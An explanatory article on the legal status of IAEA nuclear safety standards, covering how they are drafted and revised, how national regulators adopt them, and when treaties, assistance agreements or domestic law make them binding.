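# Legal status and national uptake of IAEA nuclear safety standards

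## What the IAEA safety standards are

The IAEA safety standards are a series of documents on protecting people and the environment from radiation. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental organisation in Vienna, publishes them. They cover nuclear power plants, medical uses of radiation, radioactive waste and the transport of radioactive material. The Agency's founding treaty, the Statute, took effect in 1957, and the Agency began its standards programme in 1958.

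The IAEA promotes nuclear technology as well as writing safety standards for it. Under its Statute, it exists to "accelerate and enlarge the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity". The standards reflect this, since their stated objective is to protect people and the environment without "unduly limiting" the use of nuclear facilities.

### Safety and safeguards

Most news about the IAEA concerns a different job. Safeguards are the checks by which the Agency verifies that nobody has diverted nuclear material to weapons. Safety is about accidents and radiation exposure, such as a reactor that overheats or a hospital source that goes missing. (Nuclear security, meaning protection against theft and sabotage, is a separate subject again, with its own publications.)

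The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty obliges states without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards, and the Agency's Board of Governors, made up of selected member states, can refer a breach to the UN Security Council. However, no general treaty gives the Agency the power to send safety inspectors.

Iran's dealings with the Board in 2026 show the contrast between safeguards and safety. In June, in a dispute over safeguards, the Board voted 21 to 3, with 10 abstentions, to adopt a resolution about enriched uranium in Iran that the IAEA had been unable to verify for nearly a year because it lacked access (IAEA, 2026). In September the Board took up nuclear safety, and Iran's delegation told it that responsibility for safety "rests exclusively with each State", according to the *Iran Statement at IAEA BoG* (2026) from Iran's Permanent Mission in Vienna. This was close to the orthodox view. In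 its own texts, the Agency calls the regulation of safety a national responsibility, but adds that states should cooperate because radiation can cross borders.

The Agency sends a team to review a country's safety regulation only at that country's invitation. *IAEA Praises Belgium's Commitment To Nuclear And Radiation Safety* (Dalton, 2026) describes one such visit, a follow-up on Belgium's response to the recommendations of a 2023 review. The visiting experts could advise Belgium but not impose penalties.

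### The three tiers

The IAEA's *Fundamental Safety Principles* (2006) is a short book at the top of the series. It replaced three earlier texts, on nuclear installations, radioactive waste and radiation protection, with a single objective and ten principles. Eight other organisations, including the World Health Organization and the International Labour Organization, sponsor it jointly with the IAEA. It is meant to be readable for senior officials without a technical background, and they can generally follow it.

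The Safety Requirements, the middle tier, use "shall" statements to set out what governments, regulators and operators must do to apply the principles. Seven of the planned parts are general and cover the legal framework, leadership and management, radiation protection, safety assessment, waste before disposal, decommissioning, and emergencies. The rest each cover one kind of facility or activity, including choosing a site, power plants, research reactors, fuel factories, waste disposal and transport. The IAEA completed the set in 2019 with a volume on site evaluation.

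Safety Guides, the lowest and most numerous tier, use "should" to recommend ways of meeting the Requirements. The Russian regulator, Rostechnadzor (2025), reported last December that the series holds more than 130 standards across all three tiers.

The preface to the IAEA's *Design of Electrical Power Systems for Nuclear Power Plants* (2016), a Safety Guide, explains how "shall" and "should" differ. A facility that does not meet a "shall" statement must be brought up to the required level. A "should" statement recommends a measure, but a designer may meet the Requirement in another way that is equally good. The IAEA's long-term plan for the standards (2025) keeps both the three tiers and this freedom to use alternatives.

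In a Safety Requirement, "shall" indicates how firmly the drafters hold to a point, but for most readers it is not a legal command. Many of the sentences do not name anyone who has to comply. A typical one begins "The design shall include". The Agency chose this format partly so that a national authority could adopt the text into its own rules, where "shall" would become a legal command.

### Two accidents

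Much of the present system stems from two disasters. On 26 April 1986, operators at the Chernobyl plant in Soviet Ukraine lost control of a reactor during a test. A power surge blew the reactor apart, and the explosion and fire spread radioactive material across much of Europe. On 11 March 2011, an earthquake cut off grid power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and the tsunami that followed flooded nearly all the backup generators. Cooling then failed, and three reactor cores melted.

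States responded to Chernobyl mainly with treaties. Within months they had agreed on one for early notification of accidents and another for emergency assistance, and the Convention on Nuclear Safety followed in 1994. After Fukushima, states tried to strengthen that convention while the IAEA revised its Safety Requirements.

### One subject at three levels

Loss of electricity, which caused the damage at Fukushima, is a good example of how the text of the standards becomes more specific. A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, and most designs need power to remove that heat.

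Principle 8 of the Fundamentals states that "All practical efforts must be made to prevent and mitigate nuclear or radiation accidents." The explanation below it describes a method, defence in depth, which means using several independent layers of protection so that if one fails, the next still works.

Requirement 68 in the IAEA's *SSR-2/1 (Rev. 1) Safety of Nuclear Power Plants* applies that method to a plant that has lost the grid. Such a plant needs an emergency power supply for the accidents its designers planned around. For worse ones, which engineers call design extension conditions, the design "shall include an alternate power source to supply the necessary power". The paragraphs below the Requirement fill this in:

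- The alternate source has to prevent significant damage to the core and the spent fuel even if the grid and the emergency supply both fail.
- It has to be independent of the emergency supply and physically separate from it.
- The time it takes to connect has to fit the time the batteries last.

Requirement 68 contains no figures, so an engineer could not determine from it how much diesel to store.

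The Safety Guide on electrical power recommends that an alternate supply "should be provided at or near the nuclear power plant", but only if the plant needs alternating current to reach a controlled state after losing its other power sources. The alternate source should normally stay disconnected from the unit's own power system. No single storm or other external event should be able to disable the grid, the standby generators and the alternate source together. Every fuel delivery should be tested, because fuel oil that has aged in the tank can clog the filters and stop all the generators at once. The guide gives a figure for fuel storage only as a description of national practice, reporting that most states store enough for their standby generators to run for one to two weeks without resupply.

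The standards treat independence more specifically at each level. The principle uses only the adjective "independent", the requirement calls for physical separation, and the guide covers how a single storm could affect three sources of power. The lower levels also allow more freedom to depart from the text. A designer may use a better approach than the guide's if the result still satisfies Requirement 68.

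Much of this wording dates from after the Fukushima accident, when the IAEA (2016) revised SSR-2/1 to strengthen plant designs. Tokai University's lecture slides, *SSR 2/1 (Rev. 1)* (2025), list the changes as including reinforced power supply, provision for portable equipment and better instruments for spent fuel pools. Most of the text on the alternate power source is in paragraphs 6.44A to 6.44D, which were inserted between 6.44 and 6.45. The IAEA wrote the power guide to match the revised requirements. Another revision of SSR-2/1 has since begun, according to *In Entwicklung befindliche Safety Standards*, a list of drafts maintained by the German reactor-safety institute GRS.

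### Who licenses and who answers for safety

National regulatory bodies, not the IAEA, license reactors. Principle 2 of the Fundamentals calls on every government to set up such a body with enough legal authority, skilled staff and money. The regulator has to be independent of the companies it oversees. Where the state runs the plant itself, as many states do, the branch that operates it has to be distinct from the branch that regulates it. Nobody may build or start up a facility before showing the regulator that the safety measures are adequate, and the operator has to show this again during the plant's life, as equipment ages or standards change.

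Principle 1 puts the prime responsibility for safety on the person or organization responsible for the facility or activity. A licence does not transfer that responsibility to the regulator. The licensee keeps it for the lifetime of the plant and cannot delegate it. Designers, manufacturers and contractors have their own duties, but a power company is still responsible for a flooded generator that another firm installed. The IAEA states in a footnote that operating without a licence does not remove the responsibility either.

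For backup power, the operator buys, houses and tests the generators. The regulator decides whether the arrangement is good enough and can withhold or withdraw permission to run the plant. The IAEA publishes the standard and does more only if a government asks it for help or a review.

### Treaty, soft law and regulation

A treaty is a written agreement between states, and it binds the states that have consented to it. Domestic regulation consists of the rules that a government or regulator issues under national law. It binds the people and companies in that country, and a licensee who breaks it can lose the licence. Lawyers call both treaties and domestic regulation hard law. Soft law consists of written norms, such as codes of conduct, that are meant to guide behaviour but create no legal obligation by themselves.

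The IAEA safety standards are soft law for most purposes, but they bind the Agency in its own operations and states in operations that the Agency assists. They ordinarily do not bind a state that builds a reactor with its own money or buys one from a foreign vendor.

Wording that is not binding in an IAEA standard can become binding through national law. The sentence about an alternate power source in SSR-2/1 does not by itself place a legal duty on such a state. If the state's regulator copies the sentence into a national regulation, every plant operator in the country has to comply, and an inspector can enforce it. Treaties can have a similar effect, since the nuclear safety conventions contain obligations that resemble parts of the standards and bind the states that join.

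Because the standards are not binding, each state can also decide how to apply them to older plants. Many of the design standards are meant mainly for new facilities, and the Agency accepts that some existing ones, built to earlier rules, may not fully meet them. This discretion matters for safety because existing plants are the ones that could have an accident today.

### Voluntary and widely used

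The IAEA safety standards "are not legally binding on countries", according to Madsen's *Know the IAEA Safety Standards*, an explainer that the Agency published ten years after the Fukushima accident. Member states apply them at their own discretion. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) takes the same view in *The IAEA's International Safety Standards*, and adds that countries use them in different ways.

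Countries do use the standards. ONR checked its Safety Assessment Principles, the criteria its inspectors use to judge a plant, against the IAEA texts. The Western European Nuclear Regulators' Association also drew on the standards for its common reference levels. Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the Agency, wrote in 2006 that many member states had decided to adopt the standards in their national regulations, and the IAEA's *Safety standards* page lists designers, manufacturers and operators as users alongside regulators. Most of this is the Agency's own account of its success, and ElBaradei's "many" does not specify how many states.

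The 2025 long-term plan is better evidence of the standards' wide use, because it treats that use as a constraint on drafting. The senior regulators who approved the plan wanted the standards kept stable. The IAEA's reason is that states may have built parts of them, especially the Fundamentals and Requirements, into national regulations. Most states are free to ignore the standards, but a change to them can leave those states' own law out of step. The open questions are why so many governments have tied their law to the standards in this way, and how much of what they copied is applied at the plants.

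## Writing, approving and revising a standard

An IAEA safety standard begins with a proposal from a technical officer in the Secretariat, the Agency's permanent staff. The officer looks for gaps in the existing standards, collects complaints about them, and outlines what a new or revised standard would cover. If the specialist committees and the Commission on Safety Standards accept the outline, the officer brings in outside experts and writes a draft. The committees review the draft twice, and every member state may comment between the two reviews. The IAEA's staff manual for the procedure, *Step by Step Preparation and Review Process* (2020), divides it into 14 steps and sets a minimum time for each.

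| Steps | What happens | Minimum time |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | The officer writes the proposal; colleagues, committees and Commission review it | 7 months |
| 5–6 | The officer and outside experts write the draft; colleagues check it | 3 to 13 months |
| 7 | The committees review the draft for the first time | 3 months |
| 8–9 | Member states comment, usually within 120 days; the officer answers them | 6 to 8 months |
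| 10–11 | Colleagues and committees review the draft again | 4 months |
| 12 | Editors prepare the text and the Commission endorses it | 4 months |
| 13 | The Board of Governors approves Fundamentals and Requirements | 3.5 months |
| 14 | The Agency publishes the standard | 1 month |

A Safety Guide skips step 13, because the Director General can issue it without the Board. By the manual's figures, a guide therefore takes at least 28 to 40 months, three and a half months less than a Safety Requirement. The committees and the Commission each normally meet only twice a year and want drafts two months ahead, so missing a deadline can delay a draft by half a year. At almost every review, the reviewers can also send the text back or end the project.

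### Who decides, and how

The five committees cover nuclear safety, radiation safety, transport, waste and emergencies. Under the IAEA's *Terms of Reference of the Safety Standards Committees*, any member state may nominate a senior representative to each. A state that cannot send anyone may name a "corresponding member", who receives the papers and sends written comments but generally does not attend. Meetings are in English, and each state normally pays for its own delegate.

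Membership in the Commission is narrower. The Director General appoints senior regulatory officials to four-year terms and tries to balance the regions, according to the IAEA's *Terms of Reference Commission on Safety Standards*. Spain's Nuclear Safety Council, CSN (2025), counted 25 members from 25 countries at the December 2025 meeting. The Commission settles disputes that the committees could not resolve and decides whether a finished text is fit to go to the Board or the Director General. It is not supposed to reopen technical questions at that point.

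In theory every state has a seat on the committees, but attendance has depended on interest. Tonhauser (2009), in *IAEA Technical Standards Setting*, counted more than 120 members on the transport committee and about 35 on each of the others.

The committees adopt texts by consensus. The IAEA's *Overview of International Safety Standards* (2017), a set of training slides, explains that a country that stays silent while a standard is being developed has no objections. This makes agreement possible among so many states, but a regulator with no staff free to read the draft also counts towards the consensus.

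Tonhauser, who then headed the IAEA's nuclear and treaty law section, also reported that "Lawyers are not involved in the process". The paper gives no explicit reason, but its account of the Agency's other work suggests that this is because delegates are writing soft law, so they have no legal commitment to negotiate, and because the Agency originally chose committee members strictly for their technical competence. For treaties and codes of conduct, the IAEA convenes both legal and technical experts. Lawyers become involved with the standards later, when a country turns them into law. By 2009 the Agency had helped more than 100 states to draft legislation.

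The 2020 manual has no step for legal review either. The closest equivalent is a check by a "standards specialist", who compares the draft with the Agency's mandate and glossary. The specialist may also rewrite or delete statements likely to have "adverse political, financial or other consequences for the IAEA".

### Comments on one draft

Draft DS513, a Safety Guide on leadership, management and safety culture, went to the committees for their second review in 2025, after member states had commented once. The IAEA's *Form for Comments* lists the changes the committees proposed, and the technical officer marked each one as accepted, accepted with modification, or rejected.

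A draft standard recommended that managers at all levels seek the active involvement and support of "all individuals" in the organization. ENISS, which represents European nuclear operators, asked the IAEA to delete the second "all", arguing that readers were likely to over-interpret it, and the IAEA did so. The deletion is useful to operators because an inspector could otherwise ask about every employee.

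Japan objected to the status of an appendix that described the traits of an organization with a strong safety culture. In an IAEA standard, an appendix has the same status as the main text, whereas an annex only offers examples or explanation. This appendix contained only descriptions, with no "should" statements. Japan asked the IAEA to rewrite them as recommendations or move them to an annex, and supplied a rewritten version. The IAEA moved the introductory paragraph into the body of the guide, changed "may" to "should" there, and left the descriptions unchanged. It recorded this as a modified acceptance.

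Saudi Arabia and Germany had also suggested an annex. The IAEA rejected their comments and referred them to the answer it had given Japan. Germany also complained that the Agency had rejected all its earlier comments on the appendix because the parties involved had already agreed the wording. The wording had been settled outside the procedure, which left little room to amend it. It drew on a 2020 working document that, as Saudi Arabia pointed out, was not an official IAEA publication.

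A German comment on paragraph 2.6 was rejected outright. The draft recommended that owners actively oversee safety and challenge senior management about it. Germany wanted to replace "owners" with "registrants and licensees", because the ownership of a nuclear plant is complex and could even include taxpayers. The officer replied that "Owner is not the same as tax payer", that owners have a significant impact on organizations, and that in many cases the owner does not hold the licence. The reply is sensible as management advice. But a regulator normally enforces its rules against licensees, so a country that copied the recommendation into law would have to work out who had to obey it, a problem that a lawyer in the room might have raised.

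The Agency did not give a reason for every rejection. Saudi Arabia pointed out that the draft used both "safety culture" and "culture for safety", though the IAEA's glossary defines only the first, and asked for a footnote saying whether the two terms meant the same thing. The officer wrote that the Agency had rejected the request after "IAEA internal discussion".

The comments on an earlier guide, about the functions of regulatory bodies, give a better idea of who uses the consultation of member states. In the IAEA's *Resolution of Member States Comments on DS473 Version 3*, the Agency answered 373 comments. ENISS had sent 146 of them, or 39 percent. The European Commission sent five, and the rest came from eight states: Finland, Germany, Israel, Japan, Russia, Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States. Sweden replied that it had none. No African or Latin American state appears on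 the list, although the guide was about a body that every member state is supposed to have. (The manual does give states precedence over observers such as ENISS where their comments conflict.)

The IAEA's answers on DS473 also show how consensus affects content. Russia asked for recommendations on resident inspectors, who are stationed at a plant, but the IAEA declined because not all countries use them. ENISS wanted more about cooperation between regulators when another state has already licensed a similar facility. The IAEA answered that a Safety Guide was not there "to tell Member States how to conduct their business". Even a good practice can easily be left out if only some countries follow it.

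### How long standards take

The 2025 edition of the Transport Regulations, SSR-6 (Rev. 2), took about as long as the manual envisages. The Commission approved the proposal at its meeting of 23–25 May 2023, according to a summary by Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority, *国際原子力機関（IAEA）安全基準委員会（CSS）第 53 回会合結果概要* (2023). The Board approved the final text on 21 November 2025 and the Agency had published it by December, according to the *RSS Summary Meeting Report* (2025) of the industry's World Nuclear Transport Institute. The process took about 30 months from approved proposal to publication, or roughly three years including the minimum time for preparing the proposal.

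DS547, a guide on how regulators learn from experience, has moved at a similar pace. The Commission approved the proposal in late November 2023, according to NRA's summary of its next meeting, *国際原子力機関（IAEA）安全基準委員会（CSS）第 54 回会合結果概要* (2023). Member states had until 30 April 2025 to comment, according to WNTI's *Drafts Safety Standards posted for official comment by Member States*. In March 2026, about 28 months after the proposal was approved, the draft was awaiting the Commission's endorsement.

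The NRA summaries name ten proposals that the Commission approved in 2023, and an IAEA list of drafts shows where they stood in March 2026. The Transport Regulations had been published and DS547 was nearly finished. Two guides, on natural hazards and on releasing sites from regulatory control, had reached the member state comment stage. The other six, including a revision of the Safety Requirements on radioactive waste before disposal, were still at step 5, writing the first draft. The manual gives a minimum of up to 12 months for that step, and these projects had spent between 27 and 34 months on it.

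### The plan for a faster procedure

In May 2025 the Commission adopted the long-term plan for the standards. All 26 member countries approved it, according to *Long-term strategy for IAEA safety standards adopted*, a notice from the Swiss regulator ENSI, whose director chairs the Commission. The plan called for a quicker and more flexible drafting procedure but set no new time limits.

Rostechnadzor, the Russian regulator, reported that at the meeting of 8–11 December 2025 the Commission "supported proposals" to replace the two stages of review with one, cut review periods from 120 to 60 days, and use artificial intelligence to process documents. Rostechnadzor did not say what the AI would do. It also reported an agreement to review the standards every five years. In its account of the same meeting, CSN mentions an action plan and work on improving the process, but not these details.

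The Commission supported the changes in December but had not yet adopted them. It was due to examine a draft implementation plan at its next meeting, scheduled for 16–20 March 2026. CSN (2026) reports only that members at that meeting "analysed" the strategy for updating the standards, and mentions no decision to shorten the procedure. The IAEA's March 2026 list of drafts still uses the old step numbers. On the public record, the single review and the 60-day limit remain proposals that the Commission favours.

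Halving the comment period would save two months. Dropping the second committee review and the internal check before it would save another four by the manual's minimum times, and perhaps more in practice because a draft would no longer have to wait for another half-yearly meeting. Saving six months out of 28 to 40 is worthwhile, but it would not help the six projects from 2023 that had yet to produce a draft for review.

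Of the two cuts, dropping the second committee review would do less harm. Under the manual, that review is meant only to check how the Agency has handled member states' comments, and on DS513 much of it was proofreading. Finland, China, Japan and the World Nuclear Association all reported the same wrong title for another standard, which software could probably catch. States would still lose the chance to contest a rejection, as Germany tried to do over the appendix, with little success.

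The shorter comment period looks more harmful, especially to small regulators. In that time, a state is supposed to consult its hospitals, operators and ministries and combine their views into one reply. A large regulator can keep staff on this work permanently. A report published by Japan's NRA describes the continuous work needed to get the country's views into IAEA drafts, including study meetings and notes on committee sessions. A small authority may have to find someone who reads technical English and can put other work aside. The Agency issues the covering letter in six languages but sends the draft for translation only after the Commission has endorsed it, if it is going to the Board.

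In its comments on DS513, Cuba asked the IAEA to remove the ambiguous phrase "good judgment" from a paragraph, and the officer answered that the word "good" was not in the text. The Cuban reviewers had probably worked from a translation. A sixty-day comment period would leave less time to catch such a mistake, although machine translation of the drafts, if the Agency supplied it, might partly compensate.

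Cutting the comment period from 120 days to 60 would more likely shrink the group of commenters than enlarge it, since the states that already comment are the ones best able to meet a shorter deadline. The list of commenters on DS473 suggests that small regulators hardly use the 120 days, but that is a weak reason to halve the period. According to WNTI, the transport committee discussed both improving efficiency and strengthening stakeholder involvement in November 2025. A uniform 60-day limit would serve only efficiency.

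The five-year review is separate and could add to the workload. The series has more than 130 standards, so the Agency would have to review about 26 a year. The IAEA says it published eight Specific Safety Guides in 2024. At that rate, most reviews would have to end without a revision. The long-term plan allows for this because the IAEA is to base decisions about revisions on the safety significance of the changes and the pace of developments, rather than on a text's age.

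To save time without shortening every consultation, the plan would also match the time spent on a standard to its novelty, complexity and safety significance. A narrow correction could go through quickly, while a major text would keep the full 120 days. The manual already has a short route for an addendum, in which reviewers look only at the added part. The planned rewrite of the reactor design requirements, SSR-2/1, would count as a major text. The IAEA's *Document Preparation Profile (DPP)* (2026) proposes a full revision of the 2016 text, with six committees reviewing it. That proposal was before the Commission in March 2026, so even at the manual's fastest pace the new requirements could not appear before 2028.

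## Deciding whether a standard binds a state

Approval by the Board of Governors does not make a Safety Requirement legally binding on a state that runs its nuclear programme without IAEA assistance. Whether a standard binds anyone in a particular case depends on four questions, best taken in this order.

| Question | If yes, who has to comply | Who can act on a breach |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Does the Agency run or assist the operation? | The Agency, or the assisted state for that operation | The Agency; arbitrators in a dispute |
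| 2. Does another agreement name the standard? | The parties to that agreement | The other party |
| 3. Does a treaty require states to take account of international standards? | The treaty's parties, who must consider the standards but need not copy them | Other parties, mostly through review meetings |
| 4. Has domestic law adopted the standard? | Operators, hospitals and others in that country | The national regulator and courts |

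All four questions are worth asking even after one is answered "yes", because each can show that a different party is bound. For example, an assistance agreement binds a government, while a national regulation binds a hospital or power company.

### Operations the Agency runs or assists

Deciding whether a standard binds a state starts with Article III.A.6 of the IAEA's Statute. It authorizes the Agency to write safety standards and to provide for their use in its own operations and in operations that use "materials, services, equipment, facilities, and information" supplied by or through the Agency. A state may also ask the Agency to apply the standards to any of that state's other nuclear activities.

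Under the Statute, the Agency's own inspectors check whether its operations follow its safety measures, and the Agency must correct any failure "forthwith". Outside experts first reviewed its internal radiation safety regulation in autumn 2024, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA is subject of an IRRS review mission for first time* (2024).

A state that wants help with a project applies under Article XI. The Agency may send experts to examine the project, and the Board must consider whether the proposed health and safety standards are adequate before approving it. The Agency and the state then sign an agreement. That agreement is the first place to look for the state's duty, since the Statute mostly sets out what the Agency may demand.

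To receive technical assistance from the IAEA, such as equipment or expert advice, governments sign a standard agreement, the *Revised Supplementary Agreement Concerning the Provision of Technical Assistance*. Article II obliges the government to apply the Agency's safety standards and measures to "the operations making use of the technical assistance". The duty extends to the standards "as they may be revised from time to time", so it includes revisions made after the government signed.

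The IAEA (2024) lists 146 states that had such agreements by 28 November 2024. The list includes China and South Korea, which both have large reactor fleets, but not the United States, France, Russia or Japan. An agreement does not bring a country's whole nuclear programme under the standards. Brazil's 1991 agreement, for example, would not cover a power reactor merely because a hospital elsewhere in the country had received IAEA equipment.

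It is less clear how much help makes an operation an assisted one. The Statute mentions "information", which, read literally, might bring a whole plant under the standards because an engineer consulted an IAEA handbook. The Board's first detailed rules, published as the IAEA's *The Agency's Health and Safety Measures* (1960), avoided that result by covering only assistance given under an agreement between the Agency and the state. They also excluded work with very small amounts of radioactive material, and help that in the Board's opinion would not "substantially assist" in building or operating a radiation device.

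The 1960 rules also let a government propose its own standards, which the Agency would accept if they were consistent with the Agency's and equally effective. A government that used the Agency's texts had to comply with the basic standards, which set dose limits, and with specialized regulations, but it only had to "endeavour" to meet the recommendations in codes of practice. Today's Safety Guides probably have a similar status. An assistance agreement can make a guide applicable, but its "should" statements are still recommendations.

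On 1 April 1976 the IAEA issued INFCIRC/18/Rev.1, a revision of the 1960 text, and the standard agreement cites this revision. Anyone advising on a current agreement therefore needs the 1976 version. The 1960 text shows how the Board first meant the system to work.

### Inspectors and remedies

Article XII of the Statute is headed "Agency safeguards", but it also gives the Agency health and safety powers much stronger than those of an invited review team. In a project it assists, the Agency may examine the design of a reactor and refuse approval if it does not meet the applicable safety standards. It may require the state to observe safety measures and send progress reports. Its inspectors have access "at all times to all places and data", and to people who work with the material, as needed to check compliance. The state may send officials with the inspectors, provided they do not delay them.

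The Board's 1960 rules reduced the Agency's powers. It could make at most two routine inspections a year, and only of operations above a set level of radioactive material or radiation dose. Below that level, it could inspect only after a major incident or on the Board's specific instruction. The Director General had to arrange every visit with the state.

The Agency relied heavily on the state's own reporting instead. Each year the government had to list the people who had received excessive doses and the radioactive waste it had disposed of or released. It had 48 hours to tell the Agency about a major incident, defined as a dose above 12 rem (120 millisieverts) or a fault that might cause one. That dose is about six times the yearly average that international standards now allow for workers. If a government failed to detect or report an overexposure, the Agency would probably not have made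 an extra inspection.

If inspectors do find a breach, the Statute lays down what follows:

1. The inspectors report it to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board.
2. The Board calls on the state to remedy any breach it finds, and reports the breach to all member states, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly.
3. If the state does not put things right within a reasonable time, the Board may cut or suspend assistance, call for the return of materials and equipment, or do both.
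4. The General Conference, in which every member state has a vote, may suspend a persistent violator from the rights of membership. This takes a recommendation from the Board and a two-thirds majority.

The Statute's reporting requirement makes no exception for safety. Under a literal reading, the Board would have to report a badly shielded hospital source to the Security Council in the same way as missing plutonium. A Board that wanted a government to fix the shielding would have good reason to settle the matter before making a formal finding.

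The Agency has a legal basis for using these remedies over safety, but it is hard to establish whether it has ever done so. Fisher (2023), writing about safeguards, counts six cases of non-compliance that the IAEA has reported to the Security Council. No comparable case about safety seems to have become public. The Agency may have withheld a delivery or pressed a government in private, which would leave little trace.

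The standard assistance agreement also makes it awkward for the Agency to call for the return of equipment, though it still can. Once the government's representative has collected the equipment from customs, the government owns it and takes on "full and exclusive responsibility" for handling, maintaining and disposing of it. Suspending assistance is easier, but it may hurt patients more than the officials who neglected the rules.

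As a milder route, the agreement lets either side take a dispute about its interpretation or application to three arbitrators, whose decision is final. Fisher reports that nobody has ever invoked the arbitration clauses in safeguards agreements. That finding does not cover assistance agreements, but it gives little reason to expect much arbitration under them either.

### Agreements and treaties that refer to the standards

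Where the Agency has not assisted an operation, another agreement may still refer to the standard. Tonhauser's main example is transport, where international rules for sea, air, road and rail draw on the IAEA's regulations. A second example comes from nuclear security. ElBaradei, Nwogugu and Rames reported in their 1995 article *International law and nuclear energy* that a number of states had used their bilateral cooperation agreements to require one another to follow the Agency's recommendations on physical protection. Two states could make a safety standard binding between themselves in the same way.

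States with a joint project could also ask the Agency to apply its standards to it. Under the 1960 rules, this required a further agreement to which the Agency was a party.

The wording of such a clause determines how much it demands. The standard assistance agreement contains both a strong and a weak version. The government "shall apply" the safety standards, but on physical protection it "shall be guided by" the Agency's recommendations, which leaves it room to depart from them for a good reason. The edition matters too, because a clause that names only the 2016 text of a standard does not automatically bring in a later revision. (A contract between a power company and a reactor vendor may also name an IAEA standard, but it binds the two companies and not the state.)

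The third question concerns treaties that refer to international standards in general terms. The Convention on Nuclear Safety, which covers civil nuclear power plants, does so only in its preamble. There the parties recognize that they are committing themselves to fundamental safety principles rather than "detailed safety standards", and that internationally formulated guidelines "can provide guidance" on how to achieve a high level of safety. A preamble can help a court or another party interpret a treaty's articles, but it does not normally create a duty by itself. A government could also cite this preamble to argue against a detailed reading of its obligations.

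States went further in the Joint Convention, a 1997 treaty on the safety of spent fuel and radioactive waste. Its preamble cites specific IAEA texts, including the basic standards on radiation protection. More importantly, its operative articles require each party to protect people and the environment under national legislation that has "due regard to internationally endorsed criteria and standards".

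The two treaties' articles on radiation doses show the difference. Under Article 15 of the Convention on Nuclear Safety, nobody may receive a dose above the "prescribed national dose limits". Article 24 of the Joint Convention also relies on national limits for normal operation, but those limits must be set with due regard to internationally endorsed standards. A government that set an unusually high limit for its workers would have to defend the figure under the Joint Convention, but could more easily answer under the Convention on Nuclear Safety that the limit was a national matter.

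"Due regard" is still a modest duty. A government must seriously consider the international standards when it writes its rules, and it should be able to explain a departure, but it does not have to copy them.

A year after the Convention on Nuclear Safety opened for signature, ElBaradei and colleagues wrote that the international community was "not yet willing" to make the IAEA's power plant standards binding. They contrasted the IAEA's standards with those of Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, whose safety standards are mandatory. A Euratom member state can therefore have a binding duty on a subject where the IAEA only makes recommendations.

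The last question is whether domestic law has adopted the standard, for example in a regulation or a licence condition. Adoption binds the operator, but it does not create an obligation to other states. The state can repeal the regulation without breaking international law unless a treaty or other agreement prevents it.

### A radiotherapy source and a power plant

If a public hospital receives, through the IAEA's technical cooperation programme, a cobalt source for treating cancer, and its country has signed the standard agreement, the government must apply the Agency's radiation protection standards to the use of that source. This includes revisions made after the source arrived. A radiotherapy source is also strong enough that the Agency could have inspected it routinely even under the restrictive rules of 1960.

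The government's duty does not automatically extend to the hospital, which did not sign the agreement. For a doctor or technician to face a legal penalty, the country usually needs a law, regulation or licence that contains the relevant rule, and a regulatory body to enforce it. Many countries have lacked these. The IAEA Safety Guide *Establishing the Infrastructure for Radiation Safety* reports that evaluations over many years have found many states without an adequate radiation safety infrastructure. As a result, the governments most firmly bound by the standard can be in countries where nobody can enforce it against the user.

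The duty also applies only to the assisted operation. If the same hospital buys a second radiotherapy machine with its own money, the assistance agreement does not cover that machine, although the patients and risks are much the same. A sensible government would apply the same rules to both machines, but that would be a decision under domestic law, which the agreement does not require.

When the source becomes too weak to use, the state may have another duty under the Joint Convention, which requires its parties to ensure that disused sealed sources are held, remanufactured or disposed of safely. Old sources can still be deadly. Four people died after scavengers broke open an abandoned radiotherapy source in Goiânia, Brazil, in 1987.

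Suppose the same country builds a nuclear power plant with its own money and a foreign vendor, without IAEA assistance. Its agreement with the Agency is still in force, but the plant does not use what the Agency supplied, so the answer to the first question is no. A review visit by foreign experts would probably not change this if the Agency still applied the 1960 test of substantial help with construction or operation.

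The next step is to read the cooperation agreement with the vendor's country, which may name a safety standard. If the host country has joined the Convention on Nuclear Safety, it has general duties about the plant's safety, but the detailed Requirements do not become treaty law. If it has also joined the Joint Convention, its rules for the plant's radioactive waste must give due regard to international standards.

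Domestic law then determines whether the plant must have, for example, the alternate power source described in Requirement 68 of SSR-2/1. If the national regulator has adopted the requirement, the operator must install the equipment. Otherwise, unless an agreement refers to the standard, the IAEA text places no direct duty on the operator or the state.

### Evidence of due diligence or mere advice

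A neighbouring country could still argue that the missing power source mattered legally. Customary international law, which arises from states' general practice and their belief that the practice is obligatory, requires a state to take reasonable care that activities on its territory do not cause significant harm to others. This duty, called due diligence, does not make a state responsible for every accident, so a claim would depend on what a careful state would have done.

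IAEA standards are an obvious guide to what a careful state should do, since every member state may comment on the drafts and anyone can read the published versions. A government could hardly claim not to know that a plant might lose both grid power and its emergency generators when a published Requirement covers that situation. On this argument, the standard remains non-binding, but ignoring it counts as evidence that the state was careless. The state could rebut that evidence by showing that it had protected the plant equally well in another way.

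The International Court of Justice gave the argument some support in 2010, in a case between Argentina and Uruguay about pulp mills on the river they share. It held that although the guidelines of international technical bodies were not "formally binding", each state had to take them into account so that its domestic rules were compatible with them.

That support is narrow because the treaty governing the river required the two states to keep to such guidelines where relevant. The case is therefore better authority on the third question, about treaties, than for a general rule. The court also found that general international law required environmental impact assessments for risky projects but left their content to each state. A government defending its reactor could similarly argue that general international law leaves the details of backup power to each state.

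A government could also point out that the committees count silence as agreement and work without lawyers. Using the resulting standard to judge legal fault gives the delegates' consent an effect they did not intend. If courts did this often, governments might send lawyers to the committees and agree to less. A government has a further defence for older plants, because the Agency accepts that some of them may not fully meet the newer design standards.

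The due diligence argument nevertheless seems right in a limited form. Courts can use a document as evidence of what people knew without treating it as law, and a Requirement that regulators around the world have adopted is good evidence of what care involves. A Safety Guide is much weaker evidence because its drafters expected alternatives, and so is a text that few states follow. How a court would weigh this evidence after a reactor accident is uncertain. No state brought a claim against the Soviet Union over Chernobyl, where the question would most naturally have come up.

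Veuchelen (2009), in *The legal value of general principles, technical norms and standards*, objected more broadly to relying on soft law in so important an industry. Veuchelen argued that some of the IAEA's principles and standards reappear in national law or licensing, but that most are "never 'transposed'", and that it is doubtful how well states implement and check them. Veuchelen also asked whether the system was democratic, transparent and effective enough, and called for a coherent framework of global regulation.

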